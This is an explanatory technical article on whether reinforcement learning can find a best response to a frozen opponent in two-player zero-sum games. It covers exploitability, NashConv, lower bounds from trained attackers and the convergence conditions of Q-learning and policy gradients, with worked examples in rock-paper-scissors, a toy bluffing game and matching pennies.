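# Can reinforcement learning find a best response to a fixed opponent in two-player zero-sum games?

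## Best responses, exploitability and what a trained attacker measures

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, Go, two-player poker or rock-paper-scissors, whatever one player wins the other loses. When one player's strategy is fixed, the other has at least one best response, meaning a strategy that scores at least as well against it as any other. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error, is one way to look for a best response. Researchers do this mostly to test game-playing programs. They freeze one program (the victim), train another (the attacker) to beat it, and use the attacker's winnings as a measure of the victim's weaknesses. If training stops short of a true best response, this measure understates those weaknesses, and in the largest games nobody can calculate the true figure for comparison.

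### Policies and the value of a game

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation a player can distinguish. A poker player holding a king cannot tell whether the opponent has a queen or an ace, so the policy must give the same probabilities in both cases. Everything a player has observed so far, including the player's own actions, makes up an information state, and a policy gives action probabilities for each information state. Simultaneous moves can be described in the same way. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a standard software library for research on games, turns rock-paper-scissors into a game with turns, in which one player writes down a move and lays the paper face down, the other writes down a move without seeing the first, and then both reveal.

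Write $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for player 1's expected score, the average over many games, when player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$. Player 2's expected score is $u_2=-u_1$. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that every finite game of this kind has a single game value:

$$v_1^*=\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The first expression is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee against an opponent who picks the most damaging reply. The second is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to. When both players use policies that achieve these guarantees, neither gains by changing policy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

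The value need not be zero, because one seat may have an advantage. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) lists values for five games of moderate size. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where neither player sees the other's marks, the player who moves first can expect 0.667 points per game. In a 3-by-3 version of the connection game Hex with hidden moves, the figure is 1.000, so the first player wins every time with correct play.

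### Exploitability

A best response to $\pi_2$ is any policy that reaches the maximum of $u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ over all $\pi_1$. There may be several, and at least one of them involves no randomness, since a mixture of actions scores the weighted average of its parts and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The exploitability of a single policy is the best-response score minus the game value, as in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023):

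$$\text{expl}(\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)-v_1^*$$

It is easy to forget to subtract the value of the game from the attacker's score. An attacker that moves first in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and averages 0.6 points has not shown that its victim is exploitable, because even perfect play by the victim would concede 0.667. In the small hidden Hex game, no second-player policy is exploitable, because the first player can guarantee the maximum score even against perfect play.

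Most game-playing programs have to play both seats, so researchers usually measure a pair of policies. NashConv is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\left[\max_{\pi_1'}u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)-u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\right]+\left[\max_{\pi_2'}u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2')-u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)\right]$$

The two subtracted terms cancel because the scores sum to zero, leaving the sum of the two best-response scores. The two seats' game values cancel in the same way, so NashConv also equals the sum of the two single-policy exploitabilities, and you can compute it without knowing the game value. Lanctot and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players to get the exploitability of the pair. Rudolph and colleagues describe the same quantity as the expected return of a best response that plays half its games from each seat.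 This is useful in Go, where nobody has calculated the game value under normal rules, because the break-even score is zero whatever the value is if the attacker plays both colours equally often. Some papers, including *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026), report NashConv itself, so a comparison across papers can be off by a factor of two.

### An exploitable victim and an attacker that misses it

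Suppose a victim plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| Attacker's action | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rock | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The best response is to play paper every time. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 and the victim's exploitability is 0.3. A program that used the victim's policy in both seats would have a NashConv of 0.6, which is halved to give an exploitability of 0.3.

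Suppose training leaves the attacker stuck playing rock. It loses an average of 0.1 points per game, even though playing paper would win 0.3 against the same victim. Someone who saw only the attacker's score would conclude that the victim was hard to exploit.

The general rule follows from the definition of a maximum. For any attacker policy $a$ whatsoever,

$$u_1(a,\pi_2)-v_1^*\;\le\;\max_{\pi_1}u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)-v_1^*=\text{expl}(\pi_2)$$

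and the two sides are equal only if $a$ is a best response. The attacker's score, less the game value, is therefore a lower bound on exploitability. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, state the relation for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, but it makes no difference where the policy came from. A human opponent gives a lower bound too, and so does a ten-line script. In the example, rock gives a bound of −0.1, which is true and worthless, since exploitability is never negative.

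Each attacker's score is a lower bound on the best response's score, so the highest score among several attackers gives the tightest bound. The same holds for training runs of one attacker that differ only in their random seed. The bound requires an attacker that follows the rules of the game. An attacker that could see the victim's cards might outscore every legitimate policy, so its score would not be a valid lower bound. The bound also applies to the true expected score, whereas an experiment measures an average over a finite number of games, which can be too high by luck.

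In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built an agent named Solly for small versions of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how many times a digit occurs across everyone's hidden hands. They then froze Solly and trained attackers against it. In the smallest two-player version, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against the attacker, 48% of 100 hands against elite human players and 55% of 1,000 hands against o3, a language model from OpenAI. The attacker won $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3. The humans won $4 per 100 hands, but with a standard error of $10, which is too noisy to distinguish from zero, and o3 lost $9. Testing Solly only against o3 would have revealed no weakness. Dewey and colleagues present the attacker's result as a lower bound on Solly's exploitability, because an optimal exploiter might win more.

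### How an attacker learns, and how it gets stuck

A reinforcement-learning attacker starts with more or less arbitrary behaviour and plays game after game against the victim. It receives a reward, in most board and card games simply the final result, and keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the score it can expect after taking action $a$ in information state $s$. In Q-learning, one of the basic methods, each move corrects the estimate a little:

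$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the attacker's next information state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Many versions also shrink the future term slightly to favour early rewards. The bracket is the gap between the attacker's previous estimate and an estimate based on the latest step. The policy then shifts towards actions with higher estimates, but keeps some probability on the others so that their estimates keep improving. In large games a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Policy-gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the action probabilities directly, raising those of actions that turned out better than expected.

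A simple learning rule is enough for the attacker to get stuck on rock. Suppose it tries each action once against the victim above, records the average result of each, and from then on always chooses the action with the best average. Its one trial of paper meets scissors with probability 0.2, and its one trial of scissors meets rock with probability 0.5, each giving an average of −1. Its one trial of rock wins or draws with probability 0.7. All three happen in 7% of training runs, and the attacker then plays rock forever, because an average that includes a win or a draw can never fall to −1. Further games only bring rock's average closer to its expected value of −0.1.

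Exploration, meaning occasional random actions, would correct the mistake but lower the attacker's average score. An attacker that has learned to play paper but still throws at random one time in ten averages 0.27 instead of 0.3. Dewey and colleagues therefore switched exploration off when they measured their attackers' scores.

### Why not calculate the answer?

In a small enough game, a program can compute an exact best response without learning, by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the attacker's information states, it lists the true situations the attacker might be in, weights each by the probability that chance and the victim's policy lead there, and chooses the action with the highest expected score. In the worst case the program must go through the whole game, and it needs the victim's action probabilities throughout.

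Careful engineering makes it possible to compute exact exploitability for large games. Rudolph and colleagues do so for games with up to 27 million information states in roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Poker researchers did the same in 2011 for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Timbers and colleagues cite estimates of about 10¹⁶⁰ for the no-limit version and 10¹⁷⁰ for Go, which are too many for any foreseeable computer to visit.

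Before trained attackers, the usual substitute in poker was local best response, a shallow search that uses a hand-written rule to judge the positions where it stops. It runs fast, but its results depend heavily on the set-up. Timbers and colleagues cite earlier no-limit experiments in which the measured exploitability of the same policy ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, depending on which bet sizes the search could consider. Sampling error aside, all of these figures are valid lower bounds on the policy's exploitability, so running only the set-up that gave the lowest figure would have underestimated it by a factor of more than seven.

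Small games are still useful for measuring how tight the bound is. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) computes the exact best-response score against opponents in toy poker games and reports an agent's winnings as a fraction of that score. We can't calculate this fraction for no-limit hold'em or Go because the exact best-response score is unknown.

### Beating one victim, solving the game and playing well

The equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors plays each action a third of the time. Its expected score is exactly zero against every opponent, including one that always plays rock, so it would miss the 0.3 available in the example. The best response gains the 0.3 but is much more exploitable than the victim. An opponent who plays scissors beats it every time, so its exploitability is 1, compared with the victim's 0.3.

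The same thing happens in poker. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) set an exploitability of 0.15 as the limit for safe play. In one test, a full best response to the mildest opponent had an exploitability of 3.01, about twenty times that limit. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a less severe trade-off in Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. Policies trained as responses to a population of opponents won more from fixed bots than neural fictitious self-play, a method that aims at equilibrium, but ended up more exploitable.

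Finding a best response is also easier than finding an equilibrium. In an equilibrium search, both policies are unknown and each one's best response changes whenever the other policy does, which can make naive self-play cycle. When the victim is frozen, only the attacker's policy is unknown, so the attacker faces a one-player problem. An algorithm that fails to find an equilibrium may therefore still train a good attacker in the same game.

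A successful attacker also doesn't have to be good at the game in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained attackers that win more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program, at settings where it outplays any human. The same attackers lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. The three players can't be ranked by who beats whom, so an attacker's rating against other opponents is weak evidence of how close it is to a best response.

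Exploitability also doesn't measure ordinary playing strength. A strong chess player that never varies its moves can be just as exploitable as one that always resigns. If one sequence of moves beats the strong player, a best response can win every game by repeating it.

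## Why a fixed opponent makes the game a one-player problem

A player facing a fixed opponent is in much the same position as someone playing solitaire. The opponent's next move is uncertain, like the next card in the deck, but in both cases the probabilities stay the same from one game to the next. The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward for each step and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action.

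### Putting the victim into the environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe how to turn a two-player game into a Markov decision process when both players see the current state and act at the same moment. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the attacker takes action $a$ and the victim takes action $b$, and let $R(s,a,b,s')$ be the attacker's reward. The frozen victim chooses $b$ with probability $\pi_v(b\mid s)$. Averaging over the victim's actions gives new transition probabilities and a new expected reward:

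$$T_v(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

$$r_v(s,a)=\sum_b \pi_v(b\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a,b)\,R(s,a,b,s')$$

The attacker is the only player left with a choice, and any policy that maximises its expected total reward is a best response to the victim. The rock-paper-scissors example above has a single state, and the reward for each action is the expected score shown in the table.

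When the players take turns, one step of the process runs from the attacker's move to the attacker's next turn. If a chess program answers an opening move with one reply 70% of the time and another 30%, the two resulting positions are the possible next states, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

The attacker does not have to compute these sums, because every game it plays against the victim is a random sample from them. Often it can learn only by playing. Gleave and colleagues point out that an attacker that can only watch the victim's moves does not know $T_v$, even if it knows the rules exactly. The construction requires $\pi_v$ to stay the same throughout training and to depend only on $s$, so victims with memory raise difficulties.

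### Hidden information

In poker, the attacker cannot see the victim's cards, which are part of the true state, so fixing the victim produces a partially observable Markov decision process. You can turn this into an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the attacker's information states as the states. This works only if the chance of moving from one information state to another does not depend on the attacker's own policy, which changes throughout training.

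Perfect recall ensures this. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, define it to mean that a player's current information state implies knowledge of all its earlier information states and actions. Let $h$ be a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. Its probability is the product of three factors: $c(h)$ for the chance events, $v(h)$ for the victim's choices and $a(h)$ for the attacker's choices. With perfect recall, all the histories that the attacker cannot tell apart contain the same attacker choices at the same information states. The factor $a(h)$ is therefore the same for all of them and cancels out of Bayes' rule:

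$$P(h\mid s)=\frac{c(h)\,v(h)}{\sum_{h'\in s}c(h')\,v(h')}$$

The attacker can change how often it reaches an information state, but not what that information state implies about the victim's cards.

### A bluffing game

In a game small enough to solve by hand, each player antes 1. The victim receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and the attacker receives no card. The victim can bet 1 more or check, and a check gives the attacker the victim's ante. After a bet, the attacker can fold and lose 1, or call by matching the bet. A call loses 2 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one. The frozen victim always bets with a high card and bets half the time with a low one.

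The victim checks a quarter of the time, and the attacker wins 1. The other three quarters of the time, the victim bets and the attacker makes its only decision, whether to call or fold. The victim bets a high card in half of all hands and a low card in a quarter of them, so a bet means a high card with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. Calling therefore earns 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 2 = −0.67 on average, and folding earns −1. The best response is to call every time, which earns an average of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−0.67) = −0.25 per hand.

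The game value for the attacker is −1/3 per hand. If the victim bet only a third of its low cards, a bet would mean a high card with probability 3/4. Calling and folding would then both earn −1, so the attacker could not do better than −1/3 per hand. The attacker can guarantee −1/3 by calling two thirds of bets. The frozen victim bluffs more often than a third of the time, so the attacker's best response earns −0.25. The victim's exploitability is the difference, −0.25 − (−1/3), or about 0.083.

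| Attacker | Score per hand | Score minus game value |
|---|---|---|
| Always calls | −0.25 | 0.083 |
| Calls two bets in three | −0.33 | 0 |
| Always folds | −0.50 | −0.167 |
| Sees the victim's card, against the rules | 0.25 | 0.583 |

The attacker's equilibrium policy is to call two bets in three and, as in rock-paper-scissors, it gains nothing from the victim's mistake. The last row shows the result of mistakenly giving the attacker the true state, which includes the victim's card. That attacker calls only against low cards, and its score overstates the victim's exploitability by a factor of seven.

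### Backward induction

Backward induction is the name for the exact calculation outlined earlier, which works back from the ends of the game. At an information state $s$ whose later decisions are already settled, let $u(h,a)$ be the attacker's expected score after taking action $a$ in history $h$ and making those later choices. The best action at $s$ is the one with the largest value of

$$\sum_{h\in s}c(h)\,v(h)\,u(h,a)$$

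In the bluffing game, calling gives 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 and folding gives 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75, so calling is better. We don't need to divide by the probability of a bet, since it is the same for both actions. Adding the 0.25 from hands in which the victim checks to the −0.5 from calling gives −0.25 again.

Suppose the rules also let the attacker skip the hand in advance for a fee of 0.3. Backward induction solves the later decision first. With best play the hand is worth −0.25, so the attacker should not pay the fee. A learning attacker might instead decide about the fee first, while it still folds to every bet. The hand is then worth −0.5 to it, so paying the fee looks better. But once it pays the fee every time, it never faces another bet and so never learns to call.

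Backward induction picks one action at each information state, so in a finite game with perfect recall it always finds a deterministic best response. It is also far faster than trying every deterministic policy. With 20 information states and two actions at each, there are 1,048,576 such policies, but backward induction needs only 20 comparisons. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of information states, so listing them all is useless for computation.

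A geometric argument, based on the same paper's account of linear programming, also shows this. We can describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each information state. Against a fixed victim, the expected score is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. A linear function on this solid has a maximum at a corner, and each corner is a deterministic policy. When both players can change, the problem becomes finding a saddle point over two such solids, and the solution can lie away from the corners, as with a policy that calls two bets in three.

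Without perfect recall, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose an attacker passes through two positions that look identical, and wins only if it waits in the first and strikes in the second. If it has no memory, any deterministic policy does the same thing twice and always loses. Choosing each action with equal probability wins a quarter of the time, and one bit of memory would let the attacker win every time. A neural network that receives only the latest observation can have this problem even when the game's rules allow perfect recall.

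### How hard is the exact calculation?

Backward induction visits each point of the game tree once, so its running time is proportional to the tree's size, which can be enormous even when the game's rules are short. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a full traversal of this kind as the conventional method.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the difficulty of finding the best policy depends heavily on what the player can see. If the player always knows the state, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states. Splitting the work across many processors probably doesn't speed this up much in general, but it does when transitions involve no chance, as in a game without dice or cards against an opponent that always makes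 the same move in the same position.

If the player sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems need more than polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of possible histories. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a trillion histories after 20 steps, even if the hidden system has only ten states.

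Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even unlimited computation before the game probably would not solve the problem, because in the worst case the best policy is too complicated for any player with reasonable time and memory to carry out. This matters for a trained attacker, which does nearly all its computation in advance and then has to move quickly. Restricting the search to small policies makes the problem somewhat easier, but it is still hard. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, even calculating the expected score of a given small policy is hard in the partially observable case.

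*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that polynomial-time algorithms are also unlikely to guarantee a policy within any constant factor, or any constant amount, of the best one. Such a guarantee would be almost as useful as an exact answer, because it would show how tight the attacker's lower bound is. All these results concern the worst case over a family of problems, and some victims, such as one that folds every hand, are easy to exploit however large the game is.

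Imperfect recall makes the problem hard even when the tree is small. Suppose chance picks one clause from a logical formula, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The attacker must say whether each variable in the clause is true, but before each answer it forgets the clause and its earlier answers. It wins if its answers make the clause true. Its answer about x therefore can't depend on the clause, so it can win with certainty only if a single assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Finding such an assignment is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

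### What Q-learning guarantees

When the exact calculation is too big, the attacker has to learn from samples. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-learning update described earlier converges, with probability 1, to the true value of every action in every state. The states and actions must be finite in number, the rewards bounded, and the estimates stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. There are two further conditions:

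- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\dots$ satisfy $\sum_i\alpha_i=\infty$ and $\sum_i\alpha_i^2<\infty$.

Once the estimates are correct, choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state gives a best response.

Watkins and Dayan say the most important requirement is infinitely many trials, and argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. The attacker that tried each throw once and then always played rock violated this requirement. In a finite game, a constant rate of random exploration satisfies it, because every reachable information state then has some minimum chance of occurring in each game.

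The first step-size condition ensures that the estimate can move far enough to correct any initial guess. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink so fast that the initial guess keeps half its weight forever. If the attacker in the bluffing game starts with an estimate of −2 for calling, the estimate ends up at −1.33 on average, however many times the attacker calls. That is below −1, the true value of folding.

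The second condition makes the random noise average out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate for calling never settles, because each result is either +2 or −2. Its standard deviation stays at about 0.43, more than the 0.33 gap between the values of calling and folding, so the action with the higher estimate would keep switching. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions and give a plain average of the targets.

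Watkins and Dayan's proof uses an imaginary card game. They write each step of experience on a card and stack the cards in order. To simulate an action, a player goes down the stack looking for a card with the same state and action, accepts it with a probability equal to the card's step size, and then moves to the next state written on it. The Q-learning table always holds the exact optimal values for this card game. As the stack grows, the card game's probabilities approach those of the real game, and its optimal values approach the real game's optimal values. If the opponent changed during training, the stack would mix cards from two games.

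The basic version of the theorem requires discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, but discounting isn't necessary in games that are certain to end. Watkins and Dayan sketched an extension to undiscounted problems of this kind. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, gave a more general proof that also lets the learner choose which action to try based on its past experience, as practical attackers do.

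### What policy gradients guarantee

The softmax policy gradient method stores a number $\theta_{s,a}$ for each state and action and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\theta_{s,a'}}}$$

Each update changes every number in proportion to its effect on the expected score $V$. That effect is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

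Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d(s)$ measures how often the current policy visits state $s$, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. Even an excellent action gains almost no probability if the attacker rarely visits the state or rarely chooses the action. In the bluffing game, the update towards calling is about 25 times smaller when the attacker calls 1% of the time than when it calls 50%.

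*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that this method nevertheless converges to an optimal policy in a finite discounted problem. The theorem assumes exact gradients rather than estimates from sampled games, a step size of at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ for rewards between 0 and 1, and training that starts in each state with positive probability.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed that after $t$ updates, the shortfall from the best score is at most a constant divided by $t$. The constant can be very large, because it depends on how small the probability of the best action becomes during training. The paper illustrated this with a single decision between actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With initial probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100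 updates. With the first two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

They also showed that the method can settle on a suboptimal policy if training never starts from some of the states. Their counterexample consists of one-state problems with no way to get from one to another, so it doesn't cover games where play can reach every position from the usual starting position. They left that case partly open.

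Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can take far too long. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with at most three actions per state, and gave the method exact gradients, a uniform initial policy and training starts spread evenly over all states. The number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

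$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, $\eta$ is the step size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The problem is a long chain in which each main state can only be learned after earlier ones. The learning time for each main state is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one state takes a thousand updates, the next in this sequence takes about 30,000, then 6 million, then 13 billion.

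Li and colleagues designed this problem to be difficult, and their result doesn't show that poker or Go has the same difficulty. The natural policy gradient, a different update rule, avoids the difficulty by removing the dependence on how often the policy visits each state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it needs at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score, regardless of the number of states. Li and colleagues note that this method underlies popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), though the proof covers exact updates to a table of probabilities, not PPO with a neural network.

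Another common remedy, entropy regularisation, rewards the policy for staying random. Mei and colleagues proved that this speeds up convergence, but the method then converges to a different policy. In the bluffing game, an attacker trained with a weight of 0.1 on the randomness bonus calls about 97% of the time and scores −0.259, close to the best possible −0.25. With a weight of 1, it calls only 58% of the time and scores −0.354. That score is below the game value, so even a fully converged attacker would give no evidence that the victim is exploitable.

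### Discounting can change the answer

A discount factor of 0.99 multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step the attacker waits for it. Suppose a win is worth 1 and any other result 0, and the attacker can choose between two plans. The first wins 80% of the time at step 10, and the second always wins, but at step 100.

| Plan | Win rate | Discounted value at 0.99 | Discounted value at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
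| Quick and risky | 80% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Slow and certain | 100% | 0.37 | 0.90 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a perfect learning algorithm would choose the first plan and lose a fifth of its games to a victim it could beat every time. Its win rate would still give a valid lower bound on exploitability, but more training would never tighten that bound. In this example, the attacker prefers the certain win only if the discount factor is above about 0.9975.

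Raising the discount factor toward 1 weakens the theoretical guarantees. At 0.99, the policy-gradient theorem allows a step size of no more than 0.000000125. Mei and colleagues' bound on the shortfall contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is a million times larger at 0.999 than at 0.99. If the game is certain to end, tabular Q-learning can avoid this problem by using no discount.

### Where real games depart from the theorems

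A well-controlled experiment can keep the victim fixed and the rewards bounded, but the other conditions are much harder to meet. No attacker can try every action infinitely often, and in a large game most information states never come up. Even in moderately sized games, with 6 to 27 million information states, Rudolph and colleagues trained for only 10 million steps per run, which is fewer than two steps per information state.

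The policy-gradient conditions also fail. Games normally begin from one position or one random deal, not from every possible situation, and an attacker estimates its gradients from the games it plays. If none of those games yields a reward, the estimated gradient is zero, however bad the policy is.

Large games also force the attacker to replace the table with a neural network, which removes the guarantee in two ways. One is that a correction to one estimate changes others. Suppose a very simple network has a single weight $w$, and estimates the value of one position as $w$ and of the position that always follows it as $2w$. No rewards are available, so both true values are zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, correcting the first estimate towards the second changes the weight as follows:

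$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(0.99\times 2w-w)=(1+0.98\alpha)\,w$$

If training corrects only the first position, with a step size of 0.1, the error grows by 9.8% with each correction and is more than 11,000 times larger after 100. Correcting the second position often enough would prevent this, so the result depends on which positions the training data contain. If the values were stored in a table, the two entries would be separate, and the first would move towards the second. Watkins and Dayan warned in their original paper that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

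The other is that the network may be unable to represent a best response. Agarwal and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, which compares the learned policy with the best one the network can represent. For policies based on a fixed set of features, part of their bound on the shortfall shrinks with more training. The rest doesn't, and it grows with the network's approximation error. It can be much larger if a best response often reaches positions where training rarely starts. An attacker can therefore stop improving and look fully trained when the victim's worst weakness lies in positions the attacker has hardly seen.

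## Making sure the opponent really stays fixed

The convergence results for Q-learning and policy gradients assume a stationary problem, in which the transition and reward probabilities do not change during training. Freezing the opponent's network is not always enough to ensure this.

### Matching pennies with one learner and with two

In matching pennies, an attacker and a victim each choose heads or tails. The attacker wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. If the attacker chooses heads with probability $p$ and the victim with probability $q$, the attacker's expected score is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time.

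The attacker's score changes at a rate of $4q-2$ as $p$ rises, so a simple policy-gradient learner with a step size of 0.1 makes the update

$$p\leftarrow p+0.1\,(4q-2)$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. A victim that also learns wants the attacker's score to fall, so it moves the other way:

$$q\leftarrow q-0.1\,(4p-2)$$

The table compares two attackers that both start at $p=0.6$. The first faces a victim frozen at $q=0.4$. The second faces a victim that starts at $q=0.5$ and learns, with attacker and victim updating at the same time.

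| Updates | $p$, frozen victim | Score | $p$, learning victim | $q$, learning victim | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Against the frozen victim, $p$ falls by 0.04 with each update until the attacker always chooses tails, which is the best response and scores 0.2. When both players learn simultaneously, they circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 7.7% per update until they reach the limits at 0 and 1, after which they keep cycling near those limits.

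A smaller step size slows the outward drift but doesn't stop the cycling. With a step size of 0.01, the distance grows by about 13% per cycle, and with 0.1 it more than triples. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that a broad family of learning rules behaves this way in zero-sum games, repeatedly returning close to the starting point. Their result describes idealised smooth motion. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes that learning in discrete steps only approximates this motion, and that the learners drift slowly outwards.

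Starting at the equilibrium doesn't help either. When Holeček and Lisý started REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, at the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, it always drifted away. A much larger bonus for random play only slowed the drift.

The attacker's score against a learning victim is also a poor measure of how exploitable the victim is. After 12 updates, the victim chooses heads 74% of the time, so a best response would score 0.48, but the attacker scores −0.03.

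### Victims that keep learning

If the victim keeps learning, a best response to its current policy always exists but soon goes out of date. An attacker could also exploit the way the victim learns. If we treat the victim's weights as part of the state and the whole training run as one long game, the problem is stationary again. The attacker would then have to observe the weights or infer them from all the earlier games, and its score would measure a weakness in the victim's learning rule rather than in any one policy.

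An ordinary attacker's average score over the run is a lower bound on the average score a best response would get against the victim over that run, but not on the exploitability of the victim's final version. Training both sides together can also make each too specialised to the other. Lanctot and colleagues measured this effect and called it a severe problem for independent learners.

Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Many programs rescale a network's inputs using running averages, and these have to be frozen along with the weights. If they keep updating, the same weights produce different moves. A simple check is to save an early copy of the attacker and play it against the victim at intervals. If the copy's score changes by more than sampling error, something about the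 victim has changed.

### Victims with memory

In the four robot games that Gleave and colleagues studied, ten of the eleven victims were recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. Such a victim can act differently in two identical positions because it remembers how the game reached them. The one-player problem is still stationary if the hidden state $m$ counts as part of the environment's state:

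$$b\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s,m),\qquad m'=f(m,s)$$

Here $b$ is the victim's action, and $f$ is the fixed rule the network uses to update its memory. The earlier formula for $T_v$ therefore applies to the pair $(s,m)$, not to $s$ alone.

The attacker doesn't see $m$. In the robot games, it can't work out $m$ exactly either, because $m$ depends partly on the victim's joint velocities and contact forces, which the attacker doesn't see. A best response still exists, but it may depend on everything the attacker has observed so far.

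Suppose each game consists of many rounds of matching pennies, where the attacker wins a round by matching the victim, and the victim always plays the opposite of the attacker's previous choice. An attacker that remembers its last choice can switch every round and win every round after the first. An attacker without memory that chooses heads with probability $p$ matches the victim only when its own choice changes from one round to the next. This happens with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most a half, so its average score can't exceed zero. Its training curve would be flat, just as it would be against a victim with no weakness.

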